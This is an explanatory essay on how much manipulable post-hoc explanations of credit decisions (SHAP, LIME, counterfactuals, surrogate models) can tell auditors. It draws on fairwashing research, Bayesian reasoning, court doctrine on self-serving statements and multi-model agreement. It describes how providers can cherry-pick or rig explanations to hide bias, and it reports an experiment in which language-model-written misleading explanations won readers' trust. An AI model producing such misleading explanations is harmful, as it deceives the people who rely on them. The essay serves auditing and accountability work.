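# How much manipulable explanations of automated decisions can still tell an auditor

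## Why are explanations of automated decisions distrusted when interests conflict?

An explanation of an automated decision is a statement of why a computer model decided a person's case as it did. Suppose a bank uses such a model to score loan applications. A woman who earns £30,000 a year applies, and the bank refuses her because her score is below its threshold. When she asks why, the bank replies that it would have lent her the money had she earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used an example with these figures in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted such a reply to help the applicant understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change if she wants a different result next time.

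European Union law now requires companies to explain some automated decisions. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her a poor risk. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's legal news report *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person in her position has a right to an explanation. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

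The provider is the organisation that runs the model and issues the explanation. An auditor is anyone, including a regulator, who checks the model or its explanations on behalf of others. The provider writes the explanation, but the applicant may want to use it against the provider.

### What the bank can say about one refusal

A credit model may combine dozens or hundreds of inputs, called features, in ways that nobody can understand just by looking at the model. Providers therefore often rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision without simplifying the model.

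One common type is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the decision. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from game theory. SHAP compares the applicant with a set of other cases, the reference data. It works out how the average score moves as one feature after another takes the applicant's own value, and averages those movements over every order in which the features could come. The resulting numbers, written φ, add up to the distance between her score f(x) and the average score in the reference data:

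φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average score

If the average score is 60 and an applicant's is 45, the bank might tell her that her income lowered her score by 12 points and her short time in her job lowered it by 6, while her clean repayment record raised it by 3.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another method for producing attributions. LIME generates altered versions of the applicant's data, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to her actual data. The bank could then say that, for people much like her, every extra £1,000 of income adds about one point to the score.

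A counterfactual explanation, such as the bank's sentence about £45,000, describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that the provider offers as a summary of the complex one. For example, the bank might say that it lends to people who earn at least £40,000 and have missed no payment in two years. If that rule gives the same decision as the real model for 92 out of 100 applicants, its fidelity is 92 per cent.

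### When both sides want the same thing

Ribeiro and his co-authors had in mind uses where interests did not conflict. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check that list against what she knows. They also examined a model that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. The model was therefore worse than its accuracy suggested, and the people who built it were glad to find out.

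In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone involved wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial contexts, where the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. Their standard example of an adversarial context is a refused loan. They observe that much of the technical work on explanations assumes a cooperative context, while lawyers mostly discuss adversarial ones.

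### The critique of 2022

Their argument begins with the purpose of explanations. Lawmakers and philosophers hope that explanations will build trust and let people act, either by contesting a decision or by doing better next time. Both hopes depend on the explanation being true. An applicant wrongly told that income was the obstacle will seek a pay rise for nothing and contest the wrong point. Trust in a human expert also develops over many exchanges, in which we can test what she tells us and she has a reputation to lose. But a refused applicant may get only one letter, with no way to test it.

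The provider does not want its explanation to be damaging. The bank knows that the applicant may take the letter to a lawyer, so it benefits from a letter that leaves nothing to contest. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) adds other motives. A provider might want to promote its own beliefs or earn more money. For example, a lender that offers several interest rates can give the applicant the counterfactual that leads her to the rate most profitable for the lender. The paper's cases are imagined, so they show a motive without showing how often providers act on it.

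Readers do not always question the motives of a company that explains its own decisions. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) demands of explanations, experts judged a bank's explanations of its automated decisions. Most said the explanations did not help them understand the decision and were unsuitable for assessing whether it was lawful, but the experts raised no concern about a conflict of interest between the bank and its customers. This is weak evidence, because it comes from questionnaire answers after a first look that the study itself calls superficial. It is consistent with the critics' worry that a self-serving explanation may not look self-serving.

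Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions, at least those made by complicated models, have no single true explanation against which an auditor could check the bank's version. This makes the bank's motive to mislead matter more. Suppose that a model grants loans to anyone who earns at least £45,000 or lives in one of certain districts. Our applicant earns £30,000 and lives elsewhere, so either an income of £45,000 or an address in one of those districts would have got her the loan. Both explanations are true, and nothing in the model makes either one "the" reason. But a lawyer might be much more interested in the explanation about her address, since districts often differ in their ethnic make-up.

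Mathematics does not remove the explainer's freedom to choose. Lundberg and Lee proved that exactly one set of attributions has three desirable properties, including that the attributions add up to the model's output. But the proof assumes a definition of what it means to leave a feature out of the calculation. In practice, SHAP replaces the omitted feature with values from reference data that somebody has to choose.

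So the provider can pick, from many defensible explanations, one that suits it. Bordt and colleagues find room for the choice in four places:

- **The method.** SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search measure different things, and nobody has shown that one of them is the right one. Even a single counterfactual method can leave a wide choice: on a standard German credit dataset the critics counted more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.
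- **Its settings.** LIME's answer depends on how wide a neighbourhood around the applicant it takes in, and counterfactual methods need some measure of which change counts as "small".
- **The shape of the model.** Several models can predict repayment about equally well, and agree on most applicants, while yielding different explanations for the same person.
- **The reference data.** Take the either-or rule again, count a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, and assume that income and address are unrelated. If half the people in the reference data earn £45,000 and a tenth live in a favoured district, SHAP gives her income −0.475 and her address −0.075. If the proportions are the other way round, the two numbers change places, though neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

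The bank can do all of this while telling the truth. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have succeeded with up to 10,000 more in income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later, and is accepted. Bob also had a counterfactual showing that she would have succeeded as a man, and by his own stated preference for explanations that change few features, he should have sent her that one. The explanation he sent was true, and it served the third purpose set out by Wachter and her co-authors because it told Alice how to get the loan. But it withheld the fact she needed to contest the refusal, so a true explanation is necessary for contestation but not sufficient. Hinns and colleagues also tested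 whether an outside auditor could detect such cherry-picking, and found detection extremely limited even when the auditor had full access to the explanation procedure.

According to the last step of the 2022 critique, that auditor needs query access to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the model at all. Query access means that she can submit cases of her choice and see the decisions. The critics argue that she could then test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. They conclude that in adversarial contexts post-hoc explanations of single decisions are "either trivial or harmful". They most fear that a respectable-looking explanation will persuade people that a decision was objective when it was not.

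### What the critics concede

Bordt and colleagues' verdict is harsher than some of the details in their paper. They grant that, at best, post-hoc explanations can point out some of the factors that contributed to a decision. This falls short of the law's aims, and a recipient on her own cannot tell whether her explanation does even that. They also grant that an auditor can rule out unreasonable methods, such as one whose output hardly changes when the model does. An auditor who can read the provider's code could also expose some deliberate manipulation and check that the provider used an established method with sensible settings. But they think she could not show that one of two reasonable explanations is the correct one, or that the bank should have trained a different model.

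The critique is also limited to explanations of single decisions that opaque models make from tables of personal data. The critics expect that much of it does not apply to models simple enough to read directly, but they knew of no research on such models in an adversarial setting.

Two of the four critics have since co-written a paper with a more severe result, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). It proves that, for several popular methods, an explanation does not meaningfully narrow down what the model might be if the model may be arbitrarily complex and the recipient knows nothing else about it. The proof does not assume a dishonest provider, so it also applies to a single explanation from a well-meaning bank. An explanation can become informative, however, if the recipient knows that the model is simple, or if the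 provider vouches that the explanation also holds, with little change, for cases close to the recipient's.

### From selection to fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title word of their paper, *Fairwashing*, to mean promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values when it may not. They describe how a company that fears an audit of its model might look for a surrogate that agrees with the model on most cases but treats groups more equally, and then show the auditor that surrogate. One measure of unequal treatment is the parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a bank accepts 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. A fairwashed surrogate has a smaller gap than the model it is supposed to summarise.

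*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a provider can also deliberately make these two attribution methods return harmless-looking explanations for a model that bases its decisions on race or sex.

### Four replies

The critics have shown that a provider with something to hide has both the motive and the freedom to shape its explanations. Concluding that the explanations are worthless also requires assuming that we can learn nothing from a statement its author could have shaped. That assumption can be disputed in four ways.

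One argument for trusting these explanations is that lying can harm the provider and leave evidence. Bordt and colleagues themselves remark that a provider has a reason to be truthful if the interaction lasts long enough. A bank may deal with an applicant once, but it deals with its regulator for as long as it lends. A false summary must also stay consistent with decisions that other people can see, and a provider that gives applicants conflicting explanations risks having someone compare them.

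Second, Bob chose what to tell Alice, but he was then bound by it. An applicant identical to her except for the higher income and longer employment must get the loan, or his explanation was false. Even a self-serving explanation may therefore exclude some models. It is hard to determine how many, particularly after the result of Günther and colleagues.

The third would take the choice away from the provider. A regulator could name the method, its settings and the reference data before the provider has seen any results. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard procedures of this kind rather than trying to detect manipulation afterwards. Goethals and colleagues want agreed methods and independent auditors, and full disclosure of the method and settings until those are in place. Such a rule would remove three of the four choices that Bordt and colleagues identified, but the provider would still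 choose the model itself.

The fourth combines explanations with outcome evidence, such as approval rates by group or the treatment of matched applicants who differ only in sex. The critics say this evidence makes explanations redundant. The reply is that a gap in approval rates does not show what caused it. If the bank has already stated in writing that income accounts for the gap, the auditor can compare men and women with the same income and see whether the gap disappears.

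## How can a statement still be evidence when its author could have shaped it?

An auditor learns nothing from a provider's explanation only if fair and unfair providers would issue it equally often. If unfair providers would issue it less often, receiving it is a reason to think the provider is fair, even though any provider could have written it. So to prove that a bank's letter is worthless as evidence, the critics need to show that unfair banks would send it as often as fair ones, not just that the bank could have shaped it.

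The likelihood ratio puts a number on this comparison. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio:

odds of unfairness after reading = odds before reading × P(explanation if unfair) ÷ P(explanation if fair)

A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more she has learned.

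### A worked example

Suppose an auditor reads one explanation from each of 1,000 providers, and one provider in five is unfair, meaning that its model puts women at a disadvantage. An explanation is harmless if it gives reasons that few people would contest, such as a low income, and damaging if it points to the applicant's sex or a proxy for it.

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose fair providers give a harmless explanation 95 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent of their explanations look bad by accident, perhaps because the explanation method gives weight to a feature that is merely correlated with sex. Suppose unfair providers give a harmless explanation only 60 per cent of the time, because some cannot conceal what their model does and others are afraid to.

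| | Harmless explanation | Damaging explanation | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair providers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Unfair providers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Share who are unfair | 14% | 67% | 20% |

Before reading an explanation, the auditor gives each provider a 20 per cent chance of being unfair, or odds of 1 to 4. A harmless explanation has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, and lowers the probability to about 14 per cent. A damaging one has a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8, and raises the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

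Now suppose that unfair providers can conceal their unfairness with no effort and no risk of detection. They then give harmless explanations 95 per cent of the time too. Unfair providers give 190 of the 950 harmless explanations and 10 of the 50 damaging ones. Both shares are 20 per cent, so the auditor learns nothing from the explanations about which providers are unfair.

### Admissions and reassurances

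In the first version of the example, the damaging explanation changed the auditor's beliefs much more than the harmless one did. She should expect this. Most providers of either kind give harmless explanations, so she learns little from receiving one.

How much a harmless explanation reassures an auditor depends on how many unfair providers can produce one. Because 60 per cent of them can, a harmless explanation would still leave a 13 per cent probability of unfairness even if fair providers never gave a damaging one by accident. A damaging explanation is stronger evidence of unfairness when fair providers rarely give one by accident. If they did so 1 per cent of the time instead of 5, a damaging explanation would raise the probability of unfairness to 91 per cent.

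Judges draw a similar distinction when a suspect's statement mixes confession with excuse. In *Regina v Duncan* (1981), the English Court of Appeal said that trial judges should usually tell juries that the incriminating parts "are likely to be true (otherwise why say them?)" and that the excuses do not have the same weight. But the excuses are still evidence, and in *Regina v Hammond* (1986), Mr Justice Boreham disagreed with a trial judge who had ruled otherwise.

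The Queensland Courts' guidance for judges, *Defendant's out-of-court admissions or self-serving statements*, lists three reasons from Australia's High Court for giving an excuse less weight. An excuse does not go against the speaker's interest, the speaker did not make it on oath, and nobody could cross-examine him about it. All three reasons also apply to a bank's letter that gives a harmless reason for its decision.

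The same guidance forbids prosecutors from picking out the incriminating parts of an interview and leaving out the rest. An auditor needs a similar rule. Suppose a fair bank sends 10,000 letters and 5 per cent of them look damaging by accident. An auditor who collected only those 500 letters would seem to have a strong case against the bank.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court looked more closely at why admissions deserve belief. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris confessed to transporting it, named Fredel Williamson as the owner, and later refused to testify at Williamson's trial. American courts may hear an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The Court held that this exception covers only the remarks that damage the speaker. They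 don't make the rest of a confession more credible, because one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with damaging truth. Harris had mixed the two in his first account, which included a Cuban supplier, a note with instructions and a delivery to a dumpster. He soon admitted that he had lied about all three.

A bank could do the same by admitting a minor fault, such as an out-of-date income figure, in a letter that clears its model of bias. The auditor has good reason to believe the admission, but no extra reason to believe the rest of the letter.

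Four of the nine justices thought that even Harris's admissions deserved little trust. The police had caught him with the drugs, so he had almost no hope of denying the crime, and he might get a shorter sentence by confessing and shifting the blame to Williamson. An admission is therefore convincing only if the speaker had something to lose by making it. An auditor learns nothing new when a bank admits to a gap in approval rates after a newspaper has published the figures.

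The comparison with confessions is imperfect because Harris chose his words, while a bank may let software write thousands of letters that nobody reads before they go out. A damaging letter may then reflect neither honesty nor fear of exposure. It can still be strong evidence, but only if the software produces such letters much more often for unfair models than for fair ones.

American law also lets people use a company's own statements against it. Rule 801(d)(2), in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), exempts such statements from the ban on hearsay, including employees' statements about matters within their job. According to a drafters' note that Justia reproduces, the statement need not have been against the company's interest when it was made. The exemption does not cover a company that offers its own letter to prove that the letter is true. An applicant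 can therefore use a bank's letter as evidence against the bank even if the letter was harmless to the bank when written, though the same letter may do little to help the bank in court.

### Asking for evidence of fairness

An auditor who treats explanations as evidence should ask for the kind that an unfair provider would find hardest to supply. In *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, Leben (2023) makes a compatible argument from ethics that explanations matter to the people a model judges because they are evidence of whether a past decision was fair.

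His opening case is a man whom Bank of America refused a credit card despite his excellent credit score of 820. The bank's letter mentioned a different score, which a company called SageStream had produced with a neural network. The man asked SageStream how it had calculated the score but got no satisfactory answer, so he could not tell whether the bank's reason was fair.

Leben thinks two kinds of counterfactual would have helped. Positive evidence of fairness is that a change within the applicant's control would have led to approval. It comes in degrees, since a refusal looks fairer if paying off $2,000 of debt would have been enough than if the applicant would also have had to change careers. Negative evidence of fairness is that a change in something irrelevant, such as sex or race, would *not* have led to approval. This also comes in degrees, because changing an applicant's sex might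 alter her chances slightly or a great deal.

Both kinds rest on a theory of fairness that permits unequal treatment only on the basis of things people could plausibly control. Someone who thinks a lender may use anything that predicts repayment, including the education of an applicant's parents, would ask for different counterfactuals.

Leben's view implies that SHAP and LIME are not enough. An applicant may learn from SHAP that her debts lowered her score more than any other factor, but not how much less debt would have got her the loan, or whether a man with the same debts would have got it. The view also implies that a good explanation need not help the applicant do better next time. She cannot undo the payments she missed in the past six months, but if those payments explain the refusal, she has evidence that it was fair.

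Leben does not discuss providers who manipulate their explanations, but his proposal would make some manipulation harder. Bob, the fictional lender who told Alice about her income and her time in work, gave her positive evidence and withheld the negative evidence. He did not have to lie, because nobody had asked him whether a man with Alice's record would have got the loan. If a regulator made him answer that question, he would have to admit that the man would have got it or lie in writing. Presumably some lenders who would leave out a fact would not lie about it in writing. Unfair lenders should therefore give a harmless answer to the direct question less often than they write a harmless letter of their own design. That should make the answer better evidence than the letter, though nobody has measured how much better.

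The direct question also avoids part of the critics' objection that a decision has no single true explanation. Once someone defines "Alice as a man", the model either would or would not have accepted her. But the choice of definition gives the lender back some freedom. The simplest test changes only her recorded sex. Under a stricter definition, which Leben takes from Kusner and colleagues, the test must also change whatever depends causally on her sex, which might include a career break to look after children. A model that penalises career breaks could therefore pass the simple test but fail the strict one.

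Race raises a similar problem. Several philosophers and lawyers object that race is not a single trait that one can change without changing anything else about a person. Leben replies that the test changes the features that best predict race. He claims only that the result is therefore evidence about the part race played.

### Statistics and proofs as alternatives

Explanations are one kind of evidence among several. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, compared three ways of holding automated systems to account:

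- **Theoretical guarantees** are proofs that a system has some property, such as those behind encryption. The group calls them the gold standard, but they work only if people can state both the problem and the solution in completely formal terms. Lending rarely qualifies, since people disagree about what makes a refusal fair.
- **Empirical evidence** covers a system's record as a whole. If a model approves more men than women after the auditor has controlled for other factors, she has evidence of bias that no single letter could give her. But somebody has to wait for the bad outcomes to happen, and the figures cannot settle who was to blame for one particular decision.
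- **Explanation** suits problems that nobody can specify fully in advance, and cases where the inputs may be wrong. Suppose that a bank refuses a woman because its records attribute a stranger's unpaid debt to her. Its approval rates for men and women might be perfectly equal, and she would discover the mistake only if the bank told her about the debt.

In the third case, the woman with the stranger's debt wants an explanation of what happened to her. The worked example leaves out this use of explanations, since the auditor there wanted to know what kind of provider she was dealing with. Learning that the bank is generally fair would not answer the woman's question, because a fair bank can still have got her case wrong.

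In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed distrust of the decision-maker among the reasons for demanding an explanation. Company directors, for example, may be tempted to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain their decisions even when nothing looks wrong. Five years later, Bordt and colleagues treated such a conflict of interest as a reason to disbelieve the explanation. The two positions are compatible, because a court can insist on an answer from a party with a motive to mislead and then give that answer less weight. Courts already do this with people, whose accounts of their own decisions are notoriously inaccurate, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge.

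Courts also usually have other grounds for suspicion before they hear an explanation. In most American discrimination cases, the complainant must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to explain itself. In some areas, including employment and housing, statistics about who gets excluded can be enough. Suppose these statistics have raised the probability of unfairness to 50 per cent. With the rates from the worked example, a harmless explanation then lowers it only to 39 per cent, while a damaging one raises it to 89 per cent.

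The 2017 comparison came before the experiments in which Slack and colleagues made SHAP and LIME return innocent-looking explanations for discriminatory models. The 2017 group recommended guidelines to keep explanations faithful to the model, but its optimism about what explanations could achieve depended on somebody being able to check them.

### If the rates are unknown and keep moving

Nobody knows how often real lenders, fair or unfair, give harmless explanations, and the answer matters a great deal. The next table varies the share of unfair providers who give them and keeps the other figures from the worked example.

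| Unfair providers giving a harmless explanation | Probability of unfairness after a harmless explanation | Probability of unfairness after a damaging explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 67% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 19% | 33% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 21% | 5% |

At 90 per cent, a harmless explanation is still evidence in the strict sense, but it is no longer worth an auditor's time. The claim that an explanation is worthless as evidence only if the two rates are equal is therefore true but weak. To defend explanations as useful to auditors, someone would need to show that the rates are far apart.

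The last row covers the possibility that unfair providers take so much more care over their explanations than fair ones that they give harmless explanations *more* often. A damaging explanation would then be a sign that the provider is fair. An auditor who cannot rule this out does not even know in which direction to revise her opinion.

An auditor could try to estimate how often fair and unfair banks issue harmless explanations by thoroughly examining a random sample of banks and comparing her findings with the explanations they gave. But once auditors stop investigating banks that give harmless explanations, concealment becomes more profitable and more unfair banks take it up, so last year's estimate will understate how many unfair banks do this. Only the cost of concealment and the risk of detection keep the rate down, and experiments are needed to measure both.

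An auditor can also go wrong by treating repeated statements as independent evidence. Suppose she reads ten harmless letters from one bank, multiplies her odds by 0.63 for each, and concludes that the probability of unfairness is about 0.25 per cent. But a bank that has found a way to hide its model's bias in one letter can hide it in all ten. If so, the last nine letters add almost nothing, and her estimate should stay close to 14 per cent.

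### Readers who take explanations at face value

All these calculations assume that the reader takes the provider's motives into account. An experiment in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) suggests that many readers do not. The 205 participants saw exam-style questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Of the 40 answers each participant saw, 10 were correct and had honest explanations. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations that made them look right. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

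In about 65 per cent of cases, participants said they had based their rating on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones. The average ratings were 4.53 and 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants relied on what they already knew, they were much better at telling the two apart, with average ratings of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. On the hardest questions, participants trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the correct ones. The most persuasive explanations tended to cite research or statistics in a neutral tone.

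Unlike a loan refusal, the experiment used text written by language models about questions with a right answer, and its participants had no opponent and little at stake. An applicant who has just been refused a loan may read more suspiciously. The near-tie also has a less alarming interpretation. Participants who spotted a mistake would probably have credited their own knowledge, so those who said they relied on the explanation would mostly be people who had missed it. Across all the answers, participants rated correct ones about 0.37 points higher than incorrect ones, so they did notice some difference. Still, the result is consistent with *The explanation dialogues*, where even experts raised no concern about the bank's conflict of interest.

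A reader who does not discount an explanation for the chance that its author shaped it can end up worse off than if she had received none. In the worked example, 120 of the 880 harmless explanations came from unfair providers. If those 120 went to different applicants who all took them as proof of fair treatment, the applicants would wrongly stop suspecting their providers, and 120 of the 200 unfair providers would avoid a challenge. An auditor faces less of this risk because she sees explanations from many providers, can investigate some of them to learn how far to trust the rest, and does not have to reach a verdict from a single letter.

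## What does an explanation rule out when many explanations fit?

Before a refused applicant reads the bank's explanation, she knows only that its model refuses someone with her data, which many models would do. To measure what an explanation adds, Günther and colleagues start with all the models that make the same decision about her, then rule out those for which the explanation method would return a different explanation.

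An auditor cares which models an explanation rules out. If it is true that our applicant would have got the loan with £45,000, the bank's model does not refuse all women. But it may still set the threshold at £45,000 for women and only £30,000 for men. An explanation that rules out fair and unfair models in equal proportion leaves the odds that the bank's model is fair unchanged, however many models it rules out.

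If almost any model could yield almost any explanation, an explanation would rule out hardly any models. Some of the experiments in the 2022 critique seem to support this.

### The experiments behind the critique

Bordt and colleagues worked with small public datasets. On US census records from 1994, they trained a model to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right 87 per cent of the time. They then explained its prediction for one person with two versions of SHAP, LIME, and a method that derives attributions from counterfactuals. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while the counterfactual-based method attributed the largest share of the same prediction to capital gains.

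They ran three more comparisons, each between two models:

- **German Credit.** This is the dataset on which they had counted more than 100 counterfactuals per person. They trained two models of different types, which were right 76 and 74 per cent of the time. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.
- **Diabetes.** Two models predicted from ten measurements how a patient's disease would progress, and they agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions. Their SHAP values could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed.
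- **Breast cancer.** A model trained on real diagnoses was right 96 per cent of the time. The critics trained the same kind of model on random labels, and it was right 36 per cent of the time. They found the SHAP values of the two models hard to tell apart.

The breast cancer result is the most alarming because the explanation looked the same for a good model and a useless one, so it seems to rule out nothing. But the critics compared the charts by eye, after rescaling each set of attributions to the same total size, which removed any difference in size between the two models. An auditor with access to the predictions would also have spotted the useless model quickly.

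The census result is less surprising because the four methods measure different things. The critics also report that SHAP and LIME often partly agree.

The German Credit result supports the opposing view, that an explanation can still rule out some models. A counterfactual that works for one model and fails for another is true of only the first. More than half of the counterfactuals in that experiment would have let an auditor tell the two models apart with a single query.

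### What survives disagreement

Even when a decision has many true explanations, many more can be false. Under the either-or rule about income and address, the bank can truthfully name either one, but it would be false to tell our applicant that two more years in her job would have been enough.

The same goes for the SHAP values under that rule, which changed places when the reference data changed. Although the two results differ on which feature mattered more, both show that the two features counted against her and that her time in her job, which the model ignores, had no effect.

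An auditor can therefore keep only the statements on which all acceptable explanations agree. Suppose three acceptable attributions give these sizes for one refusal:

| Attribution | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

"Income outweighs postcode" and "debt outweighs postcode" are true in every row, so both survive. "Income outweighs debt" does not, because it is false in row B. Three features can be ranked in six orders, and the two surviving statements rule out four of them.

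Averaging would have hidden the disagreement, because the averages (0.26 for income, 0.15 for debt and 0.03 for postcode) suggest a clear order. Ranges are more cautious, since they show that income (0.22 to 0.30) and debt (0.10 to 0.24) overlap, but they also lose information. If A and B swapped their debt figures, the ranges would stay the same, but income would outweigh debt in every row.

The result depends heavily on who decides which attributions are acceptable. Adding a fourth with 0.10 for income, 0.12 for debt and 0.20 for postcode would leave no statement about the order of the features that holds for all four. A bank that wants to play down its use of postcodes would prefer to leave that attribution out, so the list is more useful if someone other than the bank fixes it in advance.

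### Agreement among good models

The same rule can cover different models as well as different explanations of one model. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) applies one explanation method to every model of a given type whose error stays below a chosen limit, and keeps a statement only if it is true of all those models. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked.

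One example uses five neural networks trained on artificial data. Two features mattered equally, a third mattered less, and a fourth was irrelevant. According to SHAP, four networks relied more on one of the two equal features, and the fifth relied more on the other. The fifth network had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to ignore it. Two older methods, which average the attributions or the ranks, would have matched the majority and put one of the equal features first. The partial order placed both above the third feature without ranking them against each other. It dropped the irrelevant feature because that feature raised the prediction in some networks and lowered it in others.

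Laberge and colleagues require all models to agree on a statement, partly because majority rankings can form a cycle. Most models might rank income above debt, most might rank debt above postcode, and most might still rank postcode above income. Under unanimity, however, a single model in a thousand can rule out a statement that all the others support. The method also covers only a few types of model, and nobody has a firm rule for setting the error limit. A looser limit lets in more models, which leaves fewer statements they all support.

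Some gaps in the ranking are unavoidable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study correlated features, where some good models rely more on one feature and others rely more on its partner. They prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining, and rank every pair. If retraining replaces one kind of model with the other, a faithful ranking has to reverse the pair's order, so it can only stay the same by leaving the pair unranked. A computer has checked their proof.

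In their credit example, the correlated features are income and debt-to-income ratio. If a bank retrains the same type of model on the same data and changes only the random seed that starts the process, SHAP may rank income first about half the time. A letter that names income as the main reason may therefore reflect only the random seed. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, so the disagreements of 2022 were not limited to the critics' examples. Averaging over 25 or more models stabilises the order of features that really differ in importance and ranks interchangeable features as tied.

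Many statements about how a model works can remain even when every model has to agree on them. On census data, Laberge and colleagues examined a large family of random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. About 54 per cent of the statements that a single model would have supported held for the whole family. One of their cases was a woman who earned more than $50,000, although the forests gave her only a 4 to 20 per cent chance of doing so. Her sex contributed almost nothing to the prediction in any forest, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use such a finding to defend itself in court. An auditor should be wary of that defence because the dataset also records family relationships, with "husband" and "wife" among the possible values, so a forest could respond to her sex without using the column for sex.

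### A secret model seen through its imitators

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, used a similar idea to study COMPAS, a commercial model they could not inspect. American courts use COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The researchers looked for models that could reproduce its scores for 3,373 defendants in a Florida county.

To measure how much a model relies on a feature, they scramble that feature across people and divide the model's new error by its old one:

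reliance = error with the feature scrambled ÷ error with the feature intact

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the model's error. Among all models in a flexible class whose error was at most about 10 per cent above a benchmark's, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges do not overlap, so every imitation this accurate relied more on the second group of features than on race and sex.

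This conclusion is a little less secure than it looks. Allowing for sampling error widens the ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap. Extending the conclusion from the imitations to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that at least one good imitation relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does. A count of prior offences also partly reflects whom the police choose to arrest, so it can stand in for race.

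Laberge and colleagues returned to COMPAS to compare two men. A 22-year-old Black man charged with a misdemeanour, who had no prior offences, scored 6 out of 10. A 54-year-old white man charged with a felony, who had three prior offences, scored 3. In the best-fitting imitation, race accounted for part of the difference. In others that fitted almost as well, race accounted for none of it or had the opposite sign. Age accounted for the largest share in all of them.

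The unanimity rule therefore kept the claim that age mattered most and dropped the claim that race raised his score. Race may still have raised his score in COMPAS, since COMPAS could resemble the imitations in which it did. The imitations also used only 7 features, while COMPAS uses 137. The rule favors a provider with something to hide, because one good model that ignores race is enough to drop the claim that race mattered. To find out whether race mattered in the provider's own model, an auditor needs a claim about that model that she can check.

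### What each kind of explanation commits its author to

Explanations differ in how much they predict and how easily an auditor can prove them wrong.

| Explanation | What the bank commits itself to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: "You would have got the loan with £45,000." | One decision about one altered applicant | One query with the opposite result |
| LIME: "For people like you, £1,000 more income adds about one point." | A trend among similar cases | Many queries, and agreement on who counts as similar |
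| SHAP: "Your income lowered your score by 12 points." | An average over many mixtures of her data and the reference data | A recalculation with the same reference data and settings |
| Surrogate model: "We lend above £40,000 if you have missed no payments", with 92 per cent fidelity | The share of decisions that the rule reproduces | A large enough sample of decisions |

Only the counterfactual makes a prediction that one query can refute. Sometimes an applicant can test it without query access, by reaching the stated income and applying again. But the bank may have replaced its model by then and could blame a second refusal on the change. Ruling out this excuse would require the bank to keep the old model and say which version the letter described.

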